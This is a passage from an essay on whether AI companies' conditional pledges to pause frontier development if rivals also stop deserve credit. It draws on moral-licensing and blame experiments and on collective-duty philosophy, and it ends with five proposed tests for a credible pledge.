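The blood donors also expected to be asked to give blood soon. Amodei puts the chance of China joining a pause at "very low", so he can hardly expect to have to pause himself. An experiment by Brown and colleagues (2011) is closer to his situation. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) reports that participants read four moral dilemmas, rated how likely they would be to act well if they faced them, and then had a chance to cheat on a maths task. Those who had just predicted their own good conduct cheated more than the comparison group.

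Companies also ask for credit for things they could have done but didn't, such as releasing a model sooner or spending nothing on safety. Effron, Miller and Monin (2012), in *Inventing racist roads not taken*, studied excuses like this in six experiments with white participants. In one, described in Medical Xpress' *Rewriting personal history by inventing racist roads not taken* (2012), participants picked a criminal from a line-up. The evidence clearly pointed to a white suspect, and everyone accused him. For some participants the line-up also included a black suspect who was plainly innocent, and these participants later showed less racial sensitivity than the rest. They seem to have given themselves credit for not making an accusation that hardly anyone would have made.

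Participants also exaggerated their past restraint. In a follow-up study, everyone passed up five chances to accuse an innocent black suspect, but those whom the researchers had made worry about being prejudiced remembered passing up nine on average. A company that feels accused might likewise overestimate how recklessly it could have behaved. But the effect on conduct may be limited to people already inclined to misbehave. In his dissertation, *The immoral road not taken*, Effron (2011) reports an effect on hiring preferences only among participants with relatively prejudiced attitudes.

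Blanken and colleagues give the size of the effect in each of these experiments as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A positive number here means the people with the good intention or the clean record behaved worse afterwards.

| What participants said or did first | What the researchers then measured | People | *d* |
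|---|---|---|---|
| Showed interest in skipping a meal for a Red Cross fundraiser (Cascio and Plant, study 1) | Preference for hiring a white person | 86 | 0.54 |
| The same (study 2) | The same | 51 | 0.66 |
| Agreed to give blood (study 3) | Openly racist attitudes | 54 | 1.26 |
| Showed interest in the fundraiser (study 4) | Racial stereotypes | 74 | 0.60 |
| Predicted that they would act well in four dilemmas (Brown and colleagues) | Cheating on a maths task | 97 | 0.41 |
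| Passed up a chance to accuse an innocent black suspect (Effron and colleagues, study 3) | Preference for white people in hiring and funding | 157 | 0.25 |
| Said whether they planned to donate their organs (Blanken and colleagues) | Everyday cooperation | 38 | 0.05 |
| The same, and gave an address for a leaflet (Blanken and colleagues) | Everyday cooperation | 61 | −0.34 |

The last two experiments also looked at planning a good deed, but found either no effect or the opposite effect. They were unpublished when Blanken and colleagues included them, so someone who read only the journals in 2015 would have seen consistent evidence of licensing. *When virtue leads to villainy* (Effron and Conway, 2015) accordingly described licensing as reliable though modest, and said that planning to do good was enough to produce it.

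### When other researchers tried again

Blanken and colleagues combined 91 comparisons with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of 0.31. The comparisons averaged about 80 people, or 40 in each group. If the true effect is 0.31, an experiment of this size has less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it, so a literature made up mostly of positive results is probably missing many failures. Blanken and colleagues also found that smaller published studies reported larger effects, and that published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones. Both patterns suggest that failures went unpublished. They estimated that 21 studies were missing from the published record. Correcting for the missing results lowers the average effect to 0.18 by one method and to −0.05, effectively zero, by another.

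Attempts to replicate the experiments have mostly failed. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* reports studies with 105, 150 and 940 participants, none of which confirmed a well-known finding that people give less to charity after writing about their own good traits. In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated Monin and Miller's second experiment online with 932 Americans. The effect was close to zero for race and reversed for sex (*d* between −0.50 and −0.38). People who had been able to choose a woman for the first job were less inclined to favour a man for the second.

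*Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest test. The team drew its studies at random from the licensing literature, whereas most replication projects choose studies that are famous or already look doubtful. It registered its methods in advance and repeated the studies online with two and a half times as many participants. Of the 25 findings it tested, 73 per cent had originally shown licensing. Only 8 per cent (two findings) did so in the replications, and one of those was marginally significant. Another 72 per cent showed no effect, and 20 per cent showed the opposite, which psychologists call moral consistency: people who had done or considered something good then behaved better.

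Donnelly and colleagues note that an earlier project, Many Labs 3, did replicate Monin and Miller's result, though with a smaller effect. They also say they had to leave out studies that couldn't be run online. This omission may matter a good deal. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and grouped them by whether anybody was watching. The effect (*g*, which can be read like *d*) was 0.65 when participants knew that someone could see what they did and 0.13 when nobody could. Correcting for publication bias reduced these to 0.51 and −0.01.

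Rotella and colleagues think that licensing is mainly about reputation. Someone who has shown other people that he is good can behave a little worse without losing their good opinion. That would explain why the effect vanishes when people sit alone at a computer. The explanation fits badly with Monin and Miller's third experiment, in which changing the experimenter made almost no difference, but that experiment had only about ten people in each group. The evidence for the explanation is also weak, because the figure for observed participants is based on 11 effects from 546 people, and the corrected estimate is compatible with anything from zero to 0.79.

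The evidence for moral licensing that has held up comes from experiments in which someone was watching the participants. So there is little reason to think that a developer who privately tells himself he would stop if others did will behave worse as a result. The evidence is more relevant to public pledges, which developers make at Davos, on podcasts and in published policies, in front of the people whose good opinion they need. But those experiments measured only small lapses, in front of one experimenter, a few minutes later.

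A pledge might also make a developer behave better. After saying publicly that the race is dangerous, its leaders may find it awkward to oppose a treaty or refuse outside evaluators. Donnelly and colleagues list several proposals about when people stay consistent and when they license themselves. One is that good deeds lead to consistency when they require sacrifice and to licensing when they don't. If so, Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model would do more to keep its later conduct consistent than a remark about what it would do if China stopped. But Donnelly and colleagues say these conditions are not well understood, and it is hard to trust a theory about when an effect appears while it is unclear whether the effect exists.

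*The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* (Merritt, Effron and colleagues, 2012) found that participants who expected to do something that might look racist, such as turning down a black job candidate, first tried to establish that they weren't racist. By analogy, a company that already intends to build a more dangerous model has a motive to announce its willingness to stop. So even if pledges tended to come just before big releases, that wouldn't show that the pledges caused the releases.

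### If I don't, someone else will

Licensing concerns what people allow themselves once they feel or look virtuous. A developer that cites its rivals has a second excuse, that stopping alone would achieve nothing. Glover and Williams asked whether this is a good argument, and economists have studied whether people act on it when money is at stake.

In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested the "replacement excuse", that someone else will do it if I don't. Participants could take a selfish action for money. In some conditions, another participant would get the chance to take it if the first one declined, as a competitor steps in when a conscientious firm turns down a deal. If people generally regarded the action as immoral, participants were no more likely to take it when someone else could do so instead. They were more likely to take it only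 if there was no such social norm.

This result suggests that the replacement excuse has a strong influence on AI developers at present. Most people would condemn a company that sold nerve gas because a competitor was going to sell it anyway, but there is no comparably settled norm against training a frontier model, and many people admire it. The result also suggests that the excuse could lose influence without any change in what rivals do, if enough people came to see the work as wrong. Public resignations by employees and petitions describing the danger may contribute to that, even when no company stops as a result.

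Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech studied a situation even more like a race in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). Each participant could receive money by agreeing to the killing of a mouse, or give up the money and let it live. The mice were real, and so were the killings. In the baseline condition, each person decided alone about one mouse. In the main condition, people decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and if any of them chose the money, all eight mice died. A significantly larger share of people chose the money in groups than alone.

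This is because your refusal in the group saves the mice only if the other seven refuse too. If each of them has an independent 50 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all seven do is 1 in 128. Even if each is 90 per cent likely to refuse, it is only about 48 per cent. Falk, Neuber and Szech asked participants how likely their own decision was to matter, and these beliefs explained much of the difference. They found the same pattern in a second experiment that used donations to charity instead of mice.

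Eight frontier AI labs would be in much the same position as the participants if one careless lab were enough to cause a catastrophe. The head of each could honestly say that stopping alone would probably save nobody. But the participants decided simultaneously and couldn't make agreements, whereas AI companies can talk to one another before deciding.

The two experiments also did not measure willingness to stop. Some of the people who took the money in groups of eight would presumably have refused it if they had known that the other seven would refuse. Others would have taken it anyway, but the experiments recorded the same choice for both.

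### What onlookers punish

In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested whether people can escape blame by leaving a decision to someone else. In each group of four, the first player could divide 20 points equally, five each, or unequally, with nine each for himself and the second player and one each for the other two. He could also let the second player choose between the same two divisions. Afterwards, one of the other two players could pay to take points away from the rest of the group. The points were worth small amounts of real money.

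When the first player chose the unequal division himself, the victims punished him and largely spared the second player. When he left the choice to the second player, who chose the unequal division, the victims directed most of their punishment at the second player. First players seem to have expected this, because they delegated much more often when punishment was possible than when it wasn't.

The victims may have been wrong to be so lenient. The first player could have guaranteed them five points each, but he gave the decision to someone who stood to gain four points by treating them badly, and he could easily have guessed what would happen. Bartling and Fischbacher measured how people assign blame, which gives no reason to abandon the view that the first player was just as guilty. Any finding that the public forgives or condemns a reluctant AI developer would have the same limitation,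 because the people in the minority might have the better argument.

A developer who says "we will stop if China does" also makes its decision depend on someone else's, which might shift some of the blame. But the developer can still stop tomorrow, whereas the first player lost control of the outcome once he delegated. Nobody seems to have tested whether people forgive someone who points to another person's decision while keeping the power to act himself.

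People may also excuse others' bad behaviour because of their good deeds, as they are thought to excuse their own. Daniel Effron and Benoît Monin found in *Letting People Off the Hook* (2010) that this depends on how the good and bad deeds are related. Participants were more willing to excuse a man's sexual harassment if he had worked to prevent drug use among teenagers, but not if he had worked to prevent sexual harassment, because then he looked like a hypocrite. When it was unclear whether his behaviour was harassment, however, his work against harassment did help him, because it led participants to interpret the behaviour more kindly.

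For AI companies, the good deed and the alleged bad one both concern dangerous AI. A company says it wants to protect the world from such AI, and critics say the company is building it. If Effron and Monin's result carries over, people who already think the building is plainly wrong should be unmoved by a conditional pledge, or even put off by it, while people who aren't sure may take it as a sign that the company is being careful. The pledge would then mostly win over the undecided, and critics and supporters would move further apart.

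Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers, Paul Bloom and David Rand argue in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017) that people dislike hypocrites because their condemnation misleads others about their own conduct. In their first study, 619 people read stories about misconduct, such as an athlete taking banned drugs or a student cheating in an exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the misconduct, but only if they didn't know how that character behaved. In the second study, participants were more convinced that someone didn't do something wrong when that person condemned it than when the person directly denied doing it. In the third, participants judged hypocrites more harshly than people who had directly lied about behaving well.

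The theory predicts that people will be lenient towards hypocrites who mislead nobody. The fourth study supported this, since participants didn't think badly of a person who condemned something but admitted to doing it too. In a fifth study, confessing to an unrelated fault didn't help.

The heads of AI companies usually don't hide that they are building the technology they warn about. Amodei's warnings about the speed of AI development don't lead people to think that Anthropic has stopped training models, and he concedes that there is "a real tension" in leading a race he wants to slow. Jordan and her colleagues' study suggests that people won't hate him merely for doing what he warns against. Critics who accuse the companies of hypocrisy tend to argue instead that the companies wouldn't stop even if everybody else did. A false pledge to stop would mislead people about a company's intentions,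 which are harder to check than whether an athlete has taken drugs. The study's results imply that a company caught making such a pledge would be judged worse than a rival that had never offered to stop.

### From students to companies and the public

Students who give up ten or twenty euros, or answer a questionnaire about an imaginary cement company, face a very different decision from a board deciding whether to stop training a model worth billions. The experiments can't show whether larger stakes would make an excuse more tempting, because there is more to gain from believing it, or make people think harder about whether it is valid.

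Organisations also differ from the individuals in these experiments. The people who run a company have consciences to soothe, but its decisions go through committees, lawyers and investors who may not care whether its founder feels virtuous. Some of them will hold the company to what it has said, and others will find excuses for it more efficiently than a student in an experiment could. The analogy is weaker still for a state, because the officials who decide whether to race may have had nothing to do with the president's speech about wanting to stop.

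The experiments on blame apply to AI companies somewhat better than those on conduct. Like the participants, the people who judge an AI company are mostly ordinary members of the public with limited information. They also judge from outside, so it matters less that the participants have never run a laboratory. But a player who has just lost four points is in a different position from someone who has lost a relative, or a voter reading about an accident in another country.

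In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to assign blame for fatal crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control of a car. When only one had made a mistake, people mainly blamed that one, whether human or machine. When both had, they blamed the machine less than when it alone was at fault. A second wrongdoer can evidently reduce the blame placed on the technology. But the second wrongdoer in that experiment was a driver in the same car who should have prevented the crash, and a competing company in another country might not have the same effect.

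Opinion polls on AI cover its pace and regulation more often than blame. In *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (2025) found that 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. This suggests many people wouldn't accept falling behind as a reason to drop safety rules. The poll didn't measure whether they would blame a company less for an accident because it had offered to stop.

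A survey experiment could test quite cheaply whether such excuses change blame. Everyone would read about the same serious accident, caused by a company's AI model, and say how much they blamed the company. Half would learn that the company had publicly offered to stop if its rivals did, and half would learn nothing about its intentions. Within each half, some would read that a rival was about to release a similar model and the others that no rival was close. Comparing the four groups would separate the effect of the pledge from the effect of the competition. Researchers could also tell some respondents that the company had spent money on an agreement with its rivals, to see whether people give more credit for an attempt than for an offer. The same questions would be worth asking in countries outside the race, such as Brazil or Nigeria.

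## Does the pledge only move the blame to the rival?

"We can't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Bessent didn't offer to stop if China did, so this wasn't a conditional pledge. But critics think such a pledge, though more polite, also lets people who build dangerous AI name somebody else as the reason.

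### "They could just stop"

When more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky replied, "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* notes that the charge stings because some signatories set the pace themselves. The charge is unfair to most of the others, since a researcher can resign but can't halt the company, but it is fair to Amodei, at least if his board would let him stop.

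Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who also signed, had told CNN in June that he was driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake pedal. That is true of the industry as a whole, because nobody in it can slow the others. But Anthropic can slow itself, and has since done so by delaying the training of its next model. Sinofsky's reply counts against anyone who argues that because the industry has no brake, Anthropic has none either.

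He probably didn't want them to stop. In *Steven Sinofsky* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), a conversation published the same month, he argues that governments are rushing to regulate AI before they understand it. He seems to have meant that people who believed such warnings would act on them without waiting for Washington.

Supporting a rule for everyone doesn't always oblige someone to follow it alone. A rich woman can vote for higher taxes on the rich without sending the Treasury a cheque, because one cheque would change very little. But a man who campaigns for stricter drink-driving laws and then drives home drunk can't defend himself by saying that the roads will be dangerous whatever he does, because his own driving puts people at risk. AI companies talk as if they were like the taxpayer, but their warnings about their own products suggest they are more like the driver. To justify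 continuing, they have to show that stopping alone would leave people less safe, as Anthropic argued in February.

That argument is easier to make against stopping for good than against stopping for a while. In the limited pause Irving proposes, a company halts its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, and moves the staff to alignment and products. It can define the pause in terms of its own teams, which is much simpler than agreeing on a definition with competitors, and it resumes training if nobody follows. A company could object that the pause would use up a lead of only a few months, but it would then be defending its lead and could no longer say that it had no choice.

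### A promise that may never fall due

The economist Christian Catalini asked in July, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" Amodei himself thinks China is very unlikely to join a pause. Critics infer that a lab gives up nothing by promising to stop if China stops.

The pledge costs a company a little. Suppose a joint pause would lose the company $20 billion in sales, and it thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of one. The pledge then has an expected cost of $400 million, less whatever the company gains from its rivals pausing too, and the company pays none of it today. A pledge that costs little can still be sincere. Someone who says she would give half of a lottery jackpot to charity may be telling the truth, but that isn't enough to call her generous before she wins.

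Unlike the lottery player, AI companies and governments can change the odds. The working group whose report Weinberg discusses concluded that leaders who wanted a pause could sustain one for at least ten years. If that's right, the low odds mostly reflect what a fairly small number of people, including some of those quoting the odds, are willing to do.

Some critics deny that Anthropic made any promise. In June, campaigners for an international ban on superintelligence argued on the forum LessWrong that newspapers around the world had misreported Anthropic's proposal as a call for a pause. Anthropic had written only that it would be good for the world to have the option of pausing. The campaigners pointed out that when CNN asked Clark whether the industry should slow down, he replied that Anthropic was "going to keep building". They accused Anthropic and OpenAI of issuing vague statements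 that reassure worried people but commit the companies to nothing.

They were right about the wording, but other users pointed out that they had cut Clark's answer short. He went on to say that the world might one day want to take its foot off the gas. Another commenter argued that someone who expects AI to go well, given sensible precautions, can want the option to pause as one of those precautions without wanting a pause now. Anthropic also committed to researching verification and discussing it with policymakers, and *Akash's Shortform* called the post probably the best on AI risk from any frontier company. Still, wanting the option to pause isn't a promise to use it, so the post doesn't justify giving Anthropic credit for a conditional pledge.

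### Helping to keep the rival unwilling

A developer who complains that rivals won't stop may be helping to cause this, since competition alone gives rivals a motive to hurry. Critics also point to lobbying and to policies that a rival is bound to see as hostile.

*Mikhail Samin's Shortform* accuses Anthropic of lobbying against regulation, including rules that would have made safety policies like its own compulsory, and of mostly failing to support SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. If true, this would matter a good deal, because a law could have bound all the American laboratories at once, so that none had to fear stopping alone. The charge doesn't fit what Amodei asks for now. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), by June 2026 he wanted compulsory tests for several dangers, including biological weapons and loss of control, which went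 further than the president's executive order.

The complaint about hostile policies is harder to answer. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for tighter controls on chip exports and a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and deny them to adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In September he wrote that a coordinated slowdown needn't sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". In November he asked the US government to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

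*A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, describes the sweeping export controls that the United States introduced in October 2022 as measures to slow China's progress. So a Chinese official reading Amodei's essays would see an offer to slow down together while China stays behind and goes without American chips. He might refuse that offer but accept a pause on equal terms. Hobbes held that nobody making peace may keep a right he would deny to others, so he probably would not have called this an offer of peace.

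Amodei could reply that the controls are insurance in case the talks fail, and that they lengthen the lead American laboratories would use up by slowing down. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, also supports the controls, though he thinks describing China in aggressively adversarial terms makes a good outcome less likely. Some people who discuss how to get a pause think easing the controls might be the best way to win China over, while others fear that one-sided concessions would backfire.

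Whether export controls lower the overall risk depends on how badly they damage the talks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent with a deal and 20 per cent without one, and that export controls cut the second figure to 17 per cent by giving careful laboratories more time.

| Effect of controls on the chance of a deal | Overall risk without controls | Overall risk with controls |
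|---|---|---|
| Falls from 10% to 5% | 18.5% | 16.4% |
| Falls from 40% to 10% | 14% | 15.8% |

In the top row, but not the bottom, Amodei is right to want the controls. Even in the top row, though, they halve the chance of a deal. Someone who supports the controls for good reasons still can't describe China's refusal as a circumstance he had no part in, because he has accepted a greater chance of it in exchange for a longer lead.

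"Holding the line" also rules out offering to relax the controls, which is their most obvious use in a negotiation. A sanction that one side will never lift gives the other side no reason to make concessions. Amodei may take a tougher position in public than he would in a negotiation, but Chinese officials can only respond to what they are offered.

### An excuse that fits every racer

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin compares a post by an American technology entrepreneur, which he calls "openly domineering and jingoistic", with Scott Alexander's careful description of Plan C, his scheme for the more cautious companies to stay ahead. Buterin finds the tone completely different but the plans "basically the exact same thing". The reasoning in both is that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good side, so we must build it first.

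He draws on one of Alexander's own older essays, which distinguishes symmetric weapons from asymmetric ones. Reasoned debate is asymmetric because it works better for people who are right, while violence is symmetric because it works equally well for good and bad people. A lead in AI is symmetric, and so is the excuse for seeking one. OpenAI's founders used it about Google in 2015, Bessent uses it about China, and a Chinese official could use it about the United States. If it excuses one of them, it seems to excuse them all, and then nobody is to blame for a race that many of the people in it call dangerous.

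According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), Buterin also argues that if several laboratories followed Plan C, each would see the others' decisions as dangerous and an arms race would follow. Pace's last analogy makes a similar point about a company that worked on AI safety while its competitor built a doomsday device. The company is now switching to doomsday devices too, on the grounds that it has "more upstanding people" and is slightly smarter about safety. Its competitor would probably describe itself the same way.

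Defenders of the pledge can reply that anyone can offer an excuse, but it may be true of only some of them. If both men in a pub fight plead self-defence, a court still allows the plea and tries to find out who attacked whom. Likewise, "We would stop if they did" is true of some developers and false of others, and it can help only the first group. Alexander, who would prefer a global pause, accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree even among themselves.

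But no court judges AI developers, so each judges its own case, and nearly all of them think well of themselves. Buterin answers with a version of the golden rule, which is to treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone treated each other like that. Plan C fails this test because the laboratories can't all be in the lead, and when all of them try, they get the arms race he describes. The rule "stop if the others stop" passes, since the race could end if everyone followed it and trusted everyone else to do so. So his objection counts against the ambition to stay ahead much more than against the conditional pledge. However, the companies tend to combine the two. Amodei would slow down together with other American laboratories, but only by as much as their lead over China allows, and China's laboratories couldn't adopt the same rule about their lead over America.

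### Who gains from a slowdown?

Axios predicted in June that Amodei's proposals would revive accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The campaigners on LessWrong complained that it talked about safety to one audience while telling investors that it would accelerate faster than any rival.

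A company could benefit commercially from a conditional pledge to stop. Warning that its product is terribly powerful also advertises the product, and a condition that nobody expects to be met reassures investors that the company will keep building. This is grounds for suspicion, but a completely sincere company would benefit in the same way.

EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article from The Conversation, lists other ways the leading companies might profit. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could stop smaller competitors from catching up, especially Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. A voluntary slowdown could delay harsher laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on artificial superintelligence, and would give the companies time to earn back their spending. The article also suggests that a pause could be a convenient public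 explanation for models that had stopped improving. The timing of that last suggestion was odd, because a week earlier OpenAI had revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics.

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he will revise them whenever they get in the company's way. Karpf is especially doubtful about placing outside evaluators inside each company. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Karpf expects that evaluators who do similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for those jobs, and will be reluctant to offend a future employer. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. He thinks bank supervisors do better because the government requires banks to admit them and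 can impose large fines.

Amodei partly agrees, since his November essay includes embedded evaluators among the principles he wants in legislation. A law would give them legal backing, but somebody would still have to pay them enough to stay independent. If the evaluators can't be trusted, a Chinese laboratory has no reason to believe an American one has slowed down, and the condition in everyone's pledge becomes harder to meet.

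A selfish motive doesn't make a proposal bad. A baker with a clean kitchen who campaigns for hygiene inspections may hope that they close the dirty bakery across the road, but customers still benefit. The Next Web calls the accusation that big laboratories want to keep competitors out "a charge, not a proven motive". Meta's behaviour also complicates the accusation. Meta is big enough to benefit from rules that hurt smaller firms, yet on the day its chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier*, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

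Motives matter more for predicting what a company will do when safety and profit conflict. In September Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If he is right, Anthropic's support for such a slowdown is weak evidence that it would make the sacrifice a full stop requires.

### Campaigners ask for the same condition

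In Scott Alexander's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter of a pause repeatedly explains that he wants a treaty with China, but his opponent keeps attacking him for wanting America to pause alone. The supporter replies that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause" and quotes several campaigners as evidence. The activist group PauseAI primarily asks for an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, writes that the aim is for enough major powers to say they are willing to stop, so that no country falls behind by agreeing. David Krueger, who spoke at the recent protests, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, and then the rest of the world.

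These people think AI may kill everyone, and they have no models to sell. If they can ask for a conditional pause without evading responsibility, the condition can't be an evasion merely because a company states it. A campaigner who demanded the pledge also can't fairly call it worthless once a company makes it.

Alexander's "almost nobody" is doubtful. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander himself claims in *Against SURA* that stopping unilaterally is an increasingly popular demand, and that there is a consensus for it among rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities that have worried about AI for years. Perhaps the big campaigns ask for a treaty while many individuals in those communities want a unilateral stop.

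The defence is also limited because quoting campaigners can't show that a company deserves an excuse for building before there is a treaty. When PauseAI says that China must sign, it is describing the treaty it wants and isn't asking anyone to excuse it in the meantime. A company that says the same thing is also giving a reason to carry on building until the treaty exists.

The companies also do not always state the same condition. Krueger's first step needs only the heads of companies, and the protesters who marched in March and July asked each laboratory to pause if the other major ones did. Amodei's December statement skips to Krueger's second step, because he opposes a pause by the American industry without China.

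For people who think China will never agree, Alexander's supporter suggests that both governments build the machinery for a pause now and agree on a red line that would trigger it and green lines that would let development resume. They could then use it after a "warning shot", an accident bad enough to frighten both. Existing models would keep running throughout. Beijing rejected a slowdown in September, but it might still discuss a plan that requires nobody to stop this year. A company that thinks an immediate pause is hopeless could support this plan without stopping its training now.

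### Blame is not a fixed sum

In "Sharing Responsibility" (1985), the philosopher Michael Zimmerman denies that anyone's responsibility shrinks merely because others are responsible too. People talk, he says, as if responsibility for an outcome were a pie of fixed size, so that everyone's slice gets smaller as more people turn out to be responsible. Both sides of the argument over the pledge tend to think this way, assuming that whatever blame the rival deserves must come off the developer's share.

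In Parfit's example, two gunmen each fire a fatal shot at the same moment. If the second man had stayed at home, the first would have done the same thing with the same intention and the same result, so it would be strange if the second man's arrival halved the first man's guilt.

The case is less clear if it takes both bullets to kill the victim. Zimmerman thinks that each gunman is still as responsible as a lone killer. One can reasonably object that each did less to cause the death, because his own shot wasn't enough. But that objection doesn't depend on the second man's guilt. If the second bullet had come from a gun that fell off a shelf and went off by accident, the first man's contribution would be just as small, and nobody else would be to blame.

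The same substitution works for an AI race. Imagine that the rival laboratory is a machine that nobody can switch off or be blamed for, and that it will build the same model on the same day. If an American developer would still have an excuse for continuing, the excuse comes from its own circumstances, such as what stopping alone would achieve. The developer could still argue that people would be less safe if it stopped alone, provided that's true, but it could no longer argue that the rival is the guilty one for refusing to stop. The rival's refusal affects the developer's blame only by changing what the developer could have done and had reason to believe.

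People may make this mistake because compensation, unlike blame, has a fixed total. If a court makes two companies pay for an accident that did $10 billion of damage, every dollar one pays is a dollar less for the other to pay. When people in the car-crash experiment blamed the automated system less because the driver had also made a mistake, they may have been dividing blame as a court divides damages. They may also have thought, more defensibly, that each mistake had contributed less.

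Critics of the companies can make the same error in the other direction. Even if Anthropic or OpenAI is to blame for racing, that doesn't excuse a Chinese laboratory that would have refused every offer. A developer may be right that such a laboratory is fully to blame, but this doesn't reduce the developer's own blame.

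## What must a pledger do for its willingness to count in its favour?

Suppose a swimmer is drowning and the only boat on the beach takes four people to launch. Four strangers are sunbathing beside it. None has a duty to launch it alone, because none can. But if one of them stays on her towel, she has failed the swimmer, even if she sincerely thinks she would push if the others did.

In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties*, the philosopher Stephanie Collins argues that when only a group could do something and no such group exists, individuals must sometimes take steps towards forming one. She calls this a collectivisation duty. She accepts that duties imply ability, which makes it doubtful that anyone has a duty to do the thing itself before the group exists, but individuals can still take these steps. Once the group exists, it has the duty to act.

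A review of her later book *Group Duties* quotes a principle that members of an unorganised group have a duty "to be responsive to the others", so that they either produce the result or form a body that can. In the beach example, this would mean shouting, taking hold of the boat and adjusting to what the other three do. The woman on the towel has the right attitude, but the others can't respond to it.

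Collins's principle applies only if no other group is better able to meet the need, so a laboratory might reply that the duty belongs to governments. That reply is harder to defend if the duty rests instead on Elizabeth Kahn's argument about structural injustice, the kind Young found in the garment industry. Kahn argues that people likely to contribute to such injustice in future have a precautionary duty to act now, by responding to one another with a view to forming a group that can end it. If the same is true of catastrophic risk, a laboratory owes this effort because it is likely to help cause the harm, even if governments are better placed to prevent it.

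A pledger can start by telling its rivals that it would stop if they did. Lawford-Smith, in *Unethical Consumption & Obligations to Signal*, argues that a shopper who objects to unjust labour practices ought to signal her commitment to ethical consumption, as a first step towards acting with other people. In *Beyond Individualism*, Collins likewise defends a duty to signal one's willingness to coordinate. A public conditional pledge is a signal of this kind, so it counts for more than a private wish. But Lawford-Smith also considers whether some signals demand too little of the signaller to work as a step towards collective action, and a remark in an interview demands very little.

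Sean Aas argues in *Distributing Collective Obligation* that reasonable doubt about whether the others will do their part isn't enough to release someone from doing hers. She must also stand ready to act in case they do. This resembles Goodin's condition that you would do your part if the others did theirs, but standing ready can take preparation. A volunteer firefighter who would gladly turn out but has lent out his boots isn't ready. Similarly, a laboratory isn't ready to stop if it has promised customers a new model by March and has never asked its board what a halt would involve.

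### Five tests

These arguments suggest five tests for a conditional pledge:

1. **The condition is specific.** Rivals can't meet a condition they can't identify, and a pledger can always say that they haven't met a vague one.
2. **Rivals could realistically meet it.** A promise that depends on something practically impossible commits the pledger to nothing. The pledger should judge the odds on the assumption that it does its best to improve them.
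3. **Outsiders could check whether the pledger complied.** A rival that is deciding whether to stop needs to know that the pledger has really stopped too.
4. **The pledger works to bring the condition about.** This is the collectivisation duty itself. A company that only waits for its rivals to change their minds is still on its towel.
5. **The pledger accepts some cost now.** A company that intends to break its promise can make a free one as easily as an honest company can, so a free promise tells others very little.

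*Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal published by GovAI, shows what a specific condition might look like. Frontier models undergo evaluations for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development, and other developers, once notified, pause related work. They then analyse the capability, take precautions and resume only if they meet certain safety thresholds. Because a failed evaluation triggers the pause, developers don't have to guess whether a rival has sincerely decided to stop.

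Aditi Bagchi would limit how much a pledger must sacrifice. In *Law and the Moral Dynamics of Collective Action*, she thinks the best argument for a duty to attempt cooperation is that we are not permitted simply to predict that others will neglect their own duties. She finds that many legal rules reflect unease about such predictions, but that the law, especially tort law, increasingly allows them and sometimes seems to require them. She considers them usually permissible in collective action problems and defends a "no-martyr principle" that limits the duty to contribute.

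If she is right, a developer is entitled to predict that its rivals will race, and it needn't ruin itself to set an example. But many useful steps are far less drastic. For example, a company could put $1 billion in escrow and forfeit it if it was still training frontier models 60 days after an agreed auditor found that its named rivals had stopped. The company would risk the whole sum if it was bluffing, but would lose only the use of the money for a while if it meant what it said.

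### Pausing first

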